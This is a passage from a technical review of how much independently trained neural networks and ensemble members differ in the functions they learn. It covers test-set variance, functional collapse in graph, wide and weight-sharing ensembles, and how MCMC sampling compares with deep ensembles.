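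Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, tested whether moving the starting points closer together helps. They trained about 500,000 networks and measured f(ε), the probability that a shift of size ε in the starting weights changes the outcome. They then fitted

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

If φ were 1, halving the shift would halve the probability. In a tanh network with two neurons, φ was about 0.08, so halving the probability would require a shift nearly 6,000 times smaller. In a VGG-12 trained on MNIST with half of its labels corrupted, φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude.

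For the VGG-12, "outcome" meant which neurons in the last hidden layer had shrunk to zero. Two networks that lose different neurons could still be symmetry copies and compute the same function. Ly and Gong therefore repeated the analysis with measures of how similar the learned functions are, and again found exponents near zero, which means that making the starting points more alike hardly makes the functions more alike.

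All these experiments support the claim that networks differ on test inputs. They also show that chance largely determines which function a run reaches, since flipping one bit adds no information about the images. But this instability could mean either that runs learn different rules or just that their mistakes are scattered randomly.

### Are the differences only noise?

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) considers whether distinct functions are "a distinction without a difference". One way to check is to test whether a network's mistakes are related. If a network has learned an unusual rule, its mistakes should occur together on all the images where that rule fails. If the differences between networks are noise, a mistake on one image should not help predict mistakes on others.

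Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, ran this check by training 60,000 ResNet-9s on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

The highest-scoring runs did well by chance rather than because their networks were better. Jordan split the test set into two halves and selected the top quarter of runs on the first half. On the second half, these runs scored only 0.02 points above average.

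The mistakes were also almost independent between individual images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. If all mistakes are independent and a fraction εᵢ of runs misclassify image i, the variance of test accuracy is

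(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan measured. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy would vary by only 0.033 points between runs on an unlimited supply of similar images.

Networks with similar accuracies can still disagree on many images. The predicted standard deviation implies that, for two typical runs, one network is right and the other wrong on about 420 of the 10,000 test images. Each network is right on about half of these, so their totals of correct answers typically differ by only about 20.

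A follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), confirmed the main result with 10,000 runs in each of several settings. In every setting, the estimated variance on unlimited data was at most one-fifth of the variance on the test set. These runs lasted at most 20 epochs, which suggests that the result depends on how close training comes to convergence rather than how long it takes.

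Jordan linked the independent mistakes to a property called class-wise calibration, which Jiang and colleagues had described in 2021. Among images that 30% to 40% of networks label "cat", about 30% to 40% really are cats. With two classes, suppose a fraction q of networks choose the first class for a group of images, and a fraction q of those images belong to it. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

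q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Two randomly chosen networks should disagree about as often as a single network makes an error. This held for the ResNet-14s of Summers and Dinneen, which had an error rate of 10.0% and a disagreement rate of 10.7%. The match was worse on ImageNet, where the error rate was 28.1% and the disagreement rate was 20.7%.

On this account, every run behaves as if it drew each image's label from the same set of probabilities. The differences between runs are noise in that they do not reflect different rules, but they can still be useful because they are concentrated on images that are hard to classify.

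Independent mistakes do not completely rule out the possibility that networks learned different rules. Two rules could fail on different groups of images but be equally accurate, so accuracy would hardly vary between runs. Jordan's comparison of individual images would reveal such a split if it were large, but only five pairs of images in the whole test set deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points. However, suppose half the runs learned one rule and half another, and the choice raised or lowered the error probability on each affected image by δ. The deviation for two such images would be δ², which stays below 2 percentage points as long as δ is less than about 14 percentage points. The comparison could have missed differences of that size, or a large number of rules that each affect only a few images.

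Other experiments suggest that at least part of the disagreement is noise. When Summers and Dinneen averaged each network's predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted versions of an image, disagreement between runs fell from 10.7% to 6.9%. About a third of it depended on details that do not affect what the image shows. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that averaging the weights over the course of a single run also consistently reduced disagreement between runs, across datasets and architectures. Both kinds of averaging can also make networks more accurate, which would reduce disagreement by itself.

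### Larger differences on unfamiliar images

Jordan found two cases in which the noise explanation fails. One was the language model BERT-large, which Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. Its estimated accuracy on unlimited data had a standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Some runs turned out much worse than others, so their networks are not rival hypotheses that explain the data equally well.

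The other case is better evidence that networks learn different rules. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated how much accuracy would vary between them if they were tested on unlimited images of several kinds. On images like the training data, the standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. So a network that did well on some drawings tended to do well on others. Jordan found the same pattern on two other sets of unusual images but did not settle what causes it.

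The 1,000 networks of Laurent and colleagues show a similar contrast. The mutual information of two networks on one image lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.693), so its standard deviation across pairs is at most 0.35. If disagreement were independent between images, averaging over 10,000 images would reduce the standard deviation to 0.0035 or less. On CIFAR-100, the averages range from 0.10 to 0.12 across pairs, which is consistent with independence. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they range from 0.15 to 0.35, which is far too wide, so some pairs of networks disagree more than others across the whole set of images.

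This resembles the functions f and g from the opening section, which agree where there are training data and differ elsewhere. It is the strongest sign in these experiments that separate runs can reach distinct hypotheses, but it is indirect. Some networks may be more confident than others on all unfamiliar images, which would also widen the range of mutual information. None of the CIFAR-100 classes is correct for a house number, so disagreement there may have little to do with how the networks recognise the objects they were trained on.

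## When do independently trained networks end up with nearly the same function?

Ordinary image classifiers disagree on many images after separate training runs, but some networks disagree much less. Researchers have found full or partial functional collapse in very small networks, very wide networks, networks that process graphs, and ensembles whose members share weights. Whether this matters depends on whether the networks agree on the right answer.

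### Harmless and harmful agreement

Agreement among ensemble members is harmful when they share an error, because the ensemble then shows no epistemic uncertainty about a wrong prediction. If the data determine the answer, every member should give it, so agreement is harmless. Disagreement is zero in both cases, so we need the correct answers to distinguish them.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the members' error in a way that makes the difference precise. Let L̄ be the members' average loss, L_ens the loss of their pooled prediction, and E the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because the data are noisy. Then

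L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

The first term on the right is the error that pooling removes. They call it visible because it is zero when all members agree and grows as the members diverge. The second term is the error that remains after pooling. They call it invisible because comparing the members cannot reveal it.

For example, suppose two members predict the toss of a fair coin:

| Predictions of the two members | Average error | Visible part | Invisible part |
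|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0 |

The agreement in the top row is harmless and the agreement in the middle row is harmful. Both have a mutual information of zero.

### Very small networks

A small network can represent fewer functions than a large one, so separate runs are more likely to reach the same functional mode. Laurent and colleagues looked for such matches in their OptuNets, 392-parameter networks that classify handwritten digits. Some pairs of OptuNets had only half the average mutual information, while all pairs among their 1,000 ResNet-18s were close to the average.

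The OptuNet pairs that agreed most on digits also tended to agree on images of clothing, which they were not trained on. This suggests that they had learned related functions, since two networks with different rules could agree on digits and still disagree on clothing.

Some pairs of small networks are unusually similar, but a typical ensemble of them has not collapsed to one function. Laurent and colleagues' ensembles of OptuNets had an average mutual information of about 0.19 nats on the digits, compared with 0.27 for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. They conclude that small networks have a high chance of functional collapse, but networks with half the usual disagreement still differ considerably.

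### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks make predictions about data in which edges connect nodes, such as road networks or molecules. In the most common kind, message-passing networks, each layer updates a node by combining it with its neighbours. After three layers, a node's prediction depends on nodes up to three edges away.

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy trained five-member ensembles of these networks on eight datasets. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. The constant baseline makes the same prediction for every input. The last column is exp(single − ensemble) − 1, the relative increase in the likelihood of a typical test answer, calculated from the averages in the table.

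| Dataset and task | Constant | Single network | Ensemble | Gain in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, classification | 1.792 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% |
| Cora, classification | 1.946 | 0.612 | 0.600 | 1.2% |
| Tolokers2, classification | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| MolHIV, classification | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Artnetviews, regression | 1.425 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% |
| QM9 (5% of the data), regression | 1.404 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% |
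| Chameleon, regression | 1.415 | 0.868 | 0.749 | 12.6% |
| PEMS, regression | 1.37 | 2.51 | 2.39 | 12.7% |

Vieira and colleagues describe the gains from ensembling as below 1% in classification, except on Cora, and typically about 5% in regression. They contrast this with gains of roughly 20% in earlier studies, mostly of image data. That comparison is not entirely fair to graph networks, because the possible gain depends on the starting loss. On MolHIV, even perfect predictions would raise the likelihood by only 12%. On CiteSeer, however, the ensemble gained nothing even though perfect predictions would raise the likelihood by about 150%.

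The ensemble failed most clearly on PEMS, where the task is to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network. Its predictions were more accurate than the constant baseline's, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4, but its uncertainty estimates were much too small. It gave the true speeds only about 36% of the likelihood the baseline gave them. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at the points where the speed was known.

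A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that here assumes speeds vary smoothly along the roads, scored 0.98 and became less certain away from the measured points. The ensemble members therefore agreed where the data left the speeds uncertain. A Bayesian version of the graph network scored 1.32, so the architecture does not rule out better uncertainty estimates. That network was half as wide and had a specially scaled prior, which makes the comparison less direct.

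### Where the small gains come from

In regression, each ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the members' variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of their means (epistemic). Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's averaged mean but removed the epistemic part. On Artnetviews and QM9, the likelihood hardly changed, so nearly all of the ensemble's gain in likelihood came from more accurate predictions rather than disagreement between members. Disagreement contributed somewhat more on Chameleon.

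Epistemic variance was well below aleatoric variance in every regression task, whereas Kendall and Gal found in 2017 that it was about five times as large in a vision task. In classification, the mutual information divided by the logarithm of the number of classes rarely exceeded 0.1. This low ratio is weak evidence of collapse, because the same ratio is only about 0.06 for the ResNet-18 ensembles of Laurent and colleagues. The likelihood gains and the regression results are more convincing evidence.

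Vieira and colleagues also averaged the members' weights into a single network, which generally performed worse than an individual member. In regression, its predictions were about as inaccurate as those of the constant baseline. The members were therefore far apart in weight space even though their predictions were similar. However, averaging without first matching the neurons cannot show whether the members were nearly symmetry copies of one another.

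Vieira and colleagues checked whether ensemble members would disagree more on unfamiliar data by training them on nodes with loosely connected neighbourhoods and testing them on nodes with dense ones. On Artnetviews, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its gain over a single network stayed below 3%. On Tolokers2, the gain stayed below 1%. The ensemble did not become more useful as errors grew, although it should have if the members had made different mistakes. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

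### How message passing limits disagreement

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to smoothing. Message passing mixes each node with its neighbours, so connected nodes tend to get similar predictions. Training also brings every ensemble member close to the correct answer at the training nodes, so each member's deviation from the ensemble average is near zero there and can grow only gradually away from those nodes.

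They measure smoothness with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences along all edges:

energy(z) = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

Suppose the members fit the training labels exactly and their average energy is at most ρ. Let E_min be the lowest energy of any set of predictions that fits those labels. The variance between members, added up over all nodes, then satisfies

total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ

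where λ depends only on the graph and the position of the training nodes. It is small when some nodes have poor connections to the training nodes.

The proof has two steps. First, the members' average energy equals the energy of their mean prediction plus the average energy of their deviations from it. The mean also fits the labels, so its energy is at least E_min, and the average energy of the deviations is at most ρ − E_min. Second, if a deviation is zero at the training nodes, the sum of its squared values is at most its energy divided by λ.

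Suppose three nodes are in a row, with labels 0 and 2 at the ends. A member that predicts z in the middle has energy z² + (2 − z)², which reaches its minimum of 2 at z = 1. If half the members predict 0.5 and half predict 1.5, each has an energy of 2.5. Here λ is 2, so the bound is (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25, which equals the variance between the members. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, λ drops to about 0.098, and an energy 0.5 above the minimum would allow a total variance of about 5.1.

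The full theorem also covers members that fit the labels only approximately. It needs some condition on the fit, because adding the same constant to all of a member's predictions would not change its energy.

The weak point is ρ, since the theorem assumes smooth predictions and does not prove that trained graph networks make them. Earlier theory shows that message passing reduces the energy from layer to layer if the weights are small enough, but whether they are depends on training. The theorem also applies only to predictions about nodes, so it cannot explain the small gains on MolHIV and QM9, where the networks make one prediction per molecule. The Chameleon results fit the explanation. Neighbouring nodes in that dataset tend to have different values, so accurate predictions have to be less smooth, and the ensemble members disagreed more.

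### Wider networks

Very wide networks may disagree less with one another because each already averages over many internal parts. Kirsch (2024) develops this idea in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* by studying groups of networks. Averaging the predictions within each group makes the groups more alike, and the disagreement between groups vanishes as they grow, even if individual members still disagree. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of 1 to 12, mutual information between groups fell as group size rose.

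Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is an "implicit ensemble" of smaller ones. In ensembles of ten fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Mutual information fell on both digits and images of clothing, but it became slightly better at distinguishing the two.

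Kirsch then extracted ten overlapping sub-networks from one wide network, choosing them to be accurate and as different from each other as possible. Their mutual information was nearly as high as that of ten separately trained networks. This shows that a wide network can contain diverse parts, but not that averaging over them causes the collapse, and Kirsch does not claim it does.

Kirsch also mentions a theory of infinitely wide networks in which all ensemble members reach the same function, but calls the connection speculative. In that theory, the networks agree completely only if their outputs before training are negligible. With the usual random starting weights, each network's initial output still affects its predictions away from the training data.

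Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a more exact result for a simpler model, random-feature regression. This model is a network with one hidden layer of D neurons whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training changes only the outgoing weights. If D exceeds the number of training examples, N, many settings of the outgoing weights fit the data exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

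The average of infinitely many such networks makes the same prediction, at every input, as a single infinitely wide network. The proof assumes that training has no weight penalty, that extreme neuron outputs are rare, and that the neurons' outputs on the training examples are linearly independent. ReLU neurons can violate the last condition, though smooth approximations to them satisfy it. With a small weight penalty, the two predictions differ by at most a constant times the penalty.

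The result also helps compare finite networks. Averaging M independent networks divides the variance of their prediction by M. Making one network M times as wide has about the same effect, because the variance is roughly inversely proportional to width. An ensemble and a single network with the same total number of neurons should therefore have similar errors. Dern and colleagues found the same pattern in fully trained networks that predict house prices, although their theorem does not cover networks that learn their own features.

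Because the average member equals the infinitely wide network, the variance between members measures how far a typical member is from that network. In other words, it measures how much a prediction would change if the network were wider. In the special case where the neurons' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution,

variance at x = r²(x) · C/(D − N − 1)

Here r²(x) is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would have at x, and C does not depend on x or D. With six training examples, going from 200 to 2,000 neurons cuts the variance about tenfold while r²(x) stays the same. The members agree more, although they have no additional data. In this special case, the variance is still highest where the Gaussian process is most uncertain. With ReLU neurons, Dern and colleagues found that the variance and the Gaussian process's uncertainty could differ substantially from one input to another.

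Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement changes with size in language models, using 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings of smaller models that they trained themselves. The visible part of the error was roughly proportional to

(number of parameters)^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20

A tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%, so Kirsch's observation that disagreement shrinks with size holds for language models too. The error that members share falls faster, by 32% to 53%, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the two combined. The size of that share depends on the irreducible loss of text, which can only be estimated. Most of the ensembles also had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of parameters.

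### Members that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble reduces the cost of an ensemble by giving all members the same weight matrix W in each layer. Member i adjusts it with two vectors of its own, rᵢ and sᵢ:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1.05 million weights. Four BatchEnsemble members need about 266,000, and only 4,096 of those are not shared.

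Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared the method with a deep ensemble of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Mutual information, deep ensemble | Mutual information, BatchEnsemble | Accuracy, BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 93.8% |
| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.008 | 54.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.277 | 0.010 | not applicable |

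On the corrupted images, BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed even though it misclassified 45% of them, a clear case of harmful agreement. The deep ensemble misclassified only slightly fewer, 42.5%, but its members disagreed almost five times as much as on the ordinary test images. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's four members had nearly identical weights and almost always chose the same label.

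Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the combinations of weights BatchEnsemble can reach have zero volume among all those that separate networks can reach. This does not imply that BatchEnsemble's members compute similar functions, because a set with zero volume can contain very different networks. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover only modest networks and short training. The original BatchEnsemble study reported stronger results with larger networks and longer training, but it did not measure disagreement between members.

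### Members that start from the same pretrained model

Fine-tuned language models usually start from one pretrained model, so the members of an ensemble share most of their training history. To measure the effect of a shared history, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models together for part of a run, then split them and gave each the remaining data in a different order. Compared with fully separate runs, the fraction of disagreement lost was about

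0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

| Shared fraction of training | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

The latest tested split was at 62.5%, so the bottom row is an extrapolation. The formula must fail near the end of training, because it gives a loss of only 86% for members that share the whole run and are therefore identical.

Many ensembles of language models also use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small addition to them, the product BA of two narrow matrices. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues started LoRA members from the 62.5% point, the members disagreed two to four times less than members that continued with all their weights trainable. Combined with the formula, this implies that these LoRA members disagree roughly 8% to 15% as much as fully separate runs.

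The similarity between LoRA members' functions does not show in their weights. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares 15 members that differ only in their random seed. Their additions to the weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the resulting changes in their predictions had a correlation of 0.934. LoRA's matrix A starts at random and changes little during training, so the additions point in different directions regardless of what the members learn.

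Fine-tuning does not remove all disagreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that changing the seed noticeably altered predictions for individual examples in standard language tests. This is compatible with the losses above, which compare fine-tuned members with separately pretrained ones. The fine-tuned members can disagree far less and still answer some questions differently.

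Separate pretraining preserves more diversity but takes a lot of compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of separately pretrained language models. Some changes that need less compute also help. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), LoRA ensemble members that segment agricultural images were less diverse than fully fine-tuned ones, but random changes to the training images closed most of the gap. *POETS* (2026) reports more diversity from larger LoRA matrices and from giving members different samples of the data. Kwok and colleagues found that perturbing fine-tuned networks improved some ensembles, but not ensembles of vision transformers on CIFAR-100.

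Networks can also end up with nearly the same function when they learn from the same model. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes small models trained to imitate one large model. When the small models differed only in their random starting weights, their disagreement fell to about zero. Training them on different data restored the disagreement.

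*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) counts the errors shared by nine fine-tuned models, trained with three random seeds and three sizes of training set. All nine got the same 18 test items wrong. Some of those items may have had incorrect answer keys. On the rest, every model made the same wrong judgment about whether the answer was right, so disagreement within an ensemble of the nine could not have warned users.

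## Do sampling and variational methods reach different functions or copies of one?

A deep ensemble keeps one network from each training run. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler moves through the posterior and collects many networks. A variational method fits a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior. Sampling reaches different functions, sometimes within a single chain. A single Gaussian usually covers only one copy of one solution, and the other copies can distort its fit.

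### A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo step

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a network's weights θ as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is −log p(θ | D). The modes are the low points. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a random momentum r, with one entry for each weight, from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the particle through many small moves of size Δ. Each move adds (Δ/2)∇log p(θ | D) to r, then Δr to θ, then (Δ/2)∇log p(θ | D) at the new position to r.
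3. Compute the energy H = −log p(θ | D) + ‖r‖²/2 at the start and end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise stay at the old ones.

If the motion were exact, the energy would stay constant and every proposal would pass the acceptance test. The test corrects the errors from finite step sizes. A chain that runs long enough visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

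For separated modes, the run needed can be impractically long, because the particle can climb only as high as its energy allows. Suppose a barrier rises to a height h above a mode, the posterior around the mode is Gaussian in that direction, and motion in other directions does not interfere. The particle then has enough energy to cross in a fraction e^(−h) of steps, or about 1 in 22,000 for h = 10. In the earlier example, where the average loss rises by 0.01, h is 500, so a direct crossing would practically never happen.

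This calculation applies to a direct crossing. A chain can avoid the climb if it finds a curved path of low loss, like those described earlier. Many crossings would also not improve predictions, because they would lead to another copy of the same function.

### Comparing chains by their weights and their predictions

The standard check on whether several chains have explored the same distribution is R-hat. It compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, for one quantity at a time, such as a single weight or the predicted probability of one class for one image. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. For K long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues use in the next experiment is approximately

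R-hat ≈ 1 + ((K + 1)/K) × V/W

A value near 1 means that the chains' means differ little relative to the spread within each chain. With three chains, the common threshold of 1.1 corresponds to V/W = 0.075. Other versions take a square root, so their thresholds are not directly comparable.

Symmetry copies can make R-hat very large for weights while it stays near 1 for predictions. In the network a·tanh(wx), suppose one chain stays near (w, a) = (2, 1) and another near the sign-flipped copy (−2, −1). If the variance of w within each chain, W, is 0.01, then the variance between the chain means, V, is 8, V/W is 800 and R-hat for w is about 1,201. At x = 1, both chains predict about tanh(2) = 0.96, so R-hat for the prediction is about 1.

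R-hat computed on predictions can be good even when all the chains have missed the same functional mode, because it cannot detect a region that no chain has visited.

### Sampling an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a ResNet-20 to approximate its posterior as accurately as they could, regardless of how much computation it took. They used 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation, and batch normalization with a method that normalizes each image separately.

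Three chains ran on 512 of Google's TPU processors. Each chain discarded its first 50 samples and kept the next 240, for 720 in total. Each sample took about an hour and consisted of 70,248 small moves, each of which required a gradient over the whole training set. The three chains therefore made about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

The chains agreed much better in their predictions than in their weights. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and about 98% in a film review classification experiment. Most weights also had low R-hat values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling from different parts of weight space.

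Most weights could have these low R-hat values even if the chains had their neurons in different orders. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had nearly the same spread as under the prior. If a weight looks like a draw from the prior in every chain, its R-hat is near 1 whichever neuron it belongs to.

Individual chains also produced varied functions. For some test images, the probability a chain assigned to the correct class switched between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from sample to sample. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior density on the plane through three samples from one chain, and the samples lay on three apparently isolated peaks. Because one chain reached all three and HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, the peaks are probably parts of a connected region that looks broken up in a two-dimensional slice.

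For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. This suggests that barriers did not keep a single chain from reaching most of the functions that matter for average performance, although the chain could still have missed functions that matter for a few images.

### How close deep ensembles come to the sampled predictions

Izmailov and colleagues then used the HMC samples as a reference for methods that need less computation. Agreement is the percentage of test images on which two averaged predictions give the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower values mean a closer match. SGLD is a sampler that adds noise to ordinary training steps on small batches.

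| Method, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain, against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Variational Gaussian | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

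Even separate HMC chains differ on 6% of labels, so the top row gives a rough ceiling. Relative to that ceiling, the deep ensemble closes about 71% of the gap between a single network and HMC in agreement, and about 65% in total variation. Some of this improvement reflects higher accuracy, since two accurate predictors must agree on most images.

The deep ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, although it was not designed as a sampler. It is less close on unfamiliar inputs such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its agreement with HMC was 79.3%, compared with 86.0% between one HMC chain and the other two. Agreement with HMC does not measure quality on these images, because the deep ensemble was more accurate than HMC, at 77.0% against 70.9%.

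### Many short chains

Wiese and colleagues instead ran many independent chains and kept one sample from each, because a chain may never leave its functional mode. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of HMC that sets the trajectory length automatically, with 1,024 warm-up steps.

Their evidence about functional modes comes from a tanh network with three hidden neurons. To recognise copies among the samples, they treated each neuron's weights as one point and pooled the points from all samples. They then removed the symmetries in two stages:

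1. They searched for a plane through the origin that stayed as far as possible from the points, then reversed the signs of every neuron on one side of it.
2. They assigned each neuron to one of the three positions in the layer by comparing it with its 1,024 nearest neighbours, without letting two neurons of one network share a position. They repeated this 256 times so that the assignments became consistent across samples.

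As described earlier, one functional mode remained on one synthetic dataset and three on another. The remaining samples on the second dataset were sorted with a clustering method that requires the number of clusters as an input, which was set to three. That count therefore involves some judgement, but the clusters correspond to visibly different curves.

The predictive scores are consistent with these counts. Each score is the average log density that the averaged prediction gives to the test answers, so higher is better. On the dataset with three functional modes, 1,274 single-sample chains scored 0.79, while one chain with 1,274 samples scored 0.65. On the dataset with one mode, the scores were −0.53 and −0.56, a difference well within the standard error.

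With a larger network of three hidden layers, one chain performed as well as many chains on both datasets. This would be expected if the small network's limited capacity caused the three modes.

They also found that the average prediction stopped changing much as they added chains, long before the chains could have visited all 10^54 copies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the thousandth sample has a weight of only 1/1,000 in the average and can change it very little even if it represents an entirely new function.

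### How many chains does it take to visit every mode?

The number of chains needed depends on how likely a chain is to reach each functional mode. Wiese and colleagues give an example with three modes, which a new chain reaches with hypothetical probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

The problem is the same as collecting a full set of coupons when some are rarer than others. The expected number of chains until every mode has appeared is

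1 − (1/0.43 + 1/0.65 + 1/0.92) + (1/0.08 + 1/0.35 + 1/0.57) ≈ 13.2

Wiese and colleagues turn this average into a guarantee with Markov's inequality. If G is the number of chains needed, the inequality gives

P(G ≥ ρ) ≤ E(G)/ρ

To bring the right-hand side down to 1%, ρ must be 100 times the average, or 1,317. The published figure is 1,274, which Wiese and colleagues repeated in a 2024 summary. The difference may come from rounding, since probabilities of 0.57, 0.347 and 0.083 give about 1,274.

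Both figures are far higher than necessary. Markov's inequality uses only the average and ignores how quickly the chance of missing a mode falls. One can compute that chance directly. After n chains, the probability of having missed at least one mode is

0.43ⁿ + 0.65ⁿ + 0.92ⁿ − 0.57ⁿ − 0.35ⁿ − 0.08ⁿ

The positive terms are the probabilities of missing each mode, and the negative terms correct for double counting cases where the chains miss two modes. The term for the rarest mode dominates, so the result is close to 0.92ⁿ.

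| Number of chains | Chance of having visited all three modes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 55 | 98.98% |
| 56 | 99.06% |

So 56 chains are enough for 99% confidence. With 1,274 chains, the chance of missing a mode is about 10^−46.

The number of chains needed depends much more on the assumed probabilities than on the choice of formula. Finding a mode that one chain in 100 reaches requires 459 chains for 99% confidence, and finding one that one chain in 1,000 reaches requires about 4,600. In a real problem, both the probability of the rarest mode and the number of modes are unknown.

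Even if the chains together visit every mode, their average can be wrong. If chains cannot cross between modes, an equal average over chains weights each mode by how often chains reach it, not by its posterior probability. A mode with little posterior probability would count too heavily if many starting points lead to it, and running more chains would not correct this.

### Was the comparison with deep ensembles fair?

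Wiese and colleagues report that their many-chain method did better than deep ensembles on all nine of their datasets, with both the small and the larger network. However, their ensembles had only ten members and, more seriously for the comparison, those members had barely trained.

Each member of the larger network took 1,000 training steps with RMSProp and a learning rate of 0.0001. RMSProp divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so under a steady gradient a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, or about 0.1 over the whole run. The prior's standard deviation was 1, so the networks could hardly move from their random starting weights towards typical posterior values.

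The scores are consistent with this. The larger network's ensembles scored between −1.99 and −2.20 on all nine datasets, although the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Wiese and colleagues standardised the synthetic datasets to mean 0 and variance 1. On such data, predicting the same standard Gaussian for every input scores about −1.42, better than the ensembles.

*Connecting the Dots*, a later paper by Sommer and colleagues, used trained ensembles of ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

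| Dataset | Ensemble, Wiese and colleagues | 1,274 chains, Wiese and colleagues | Ensemble, Sommer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | −2.17 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Concrete | −2.03 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| Energy | −1.99 | 2.07 | 1.93 |
| Yacht | −2.18 | 3.31 | 2.55 |

The architectures differ, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but most of the apparent advantage of sampling disappears. Comparing many chains with one chain is more informative because both used the same sampler and number of samples.

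### Starting chains from trained networks

Chains that start from random weights often fail before they reach a good solution. Sommer and colleagues found that many chains in ReLU networks became stuck almost immediately and predicted worse than a linear model. One cause is inactive neurons. If every ReLU neuron in a layer outputs zero for all the data, the training loss has no gradient with respect to that layer's incoming weights.

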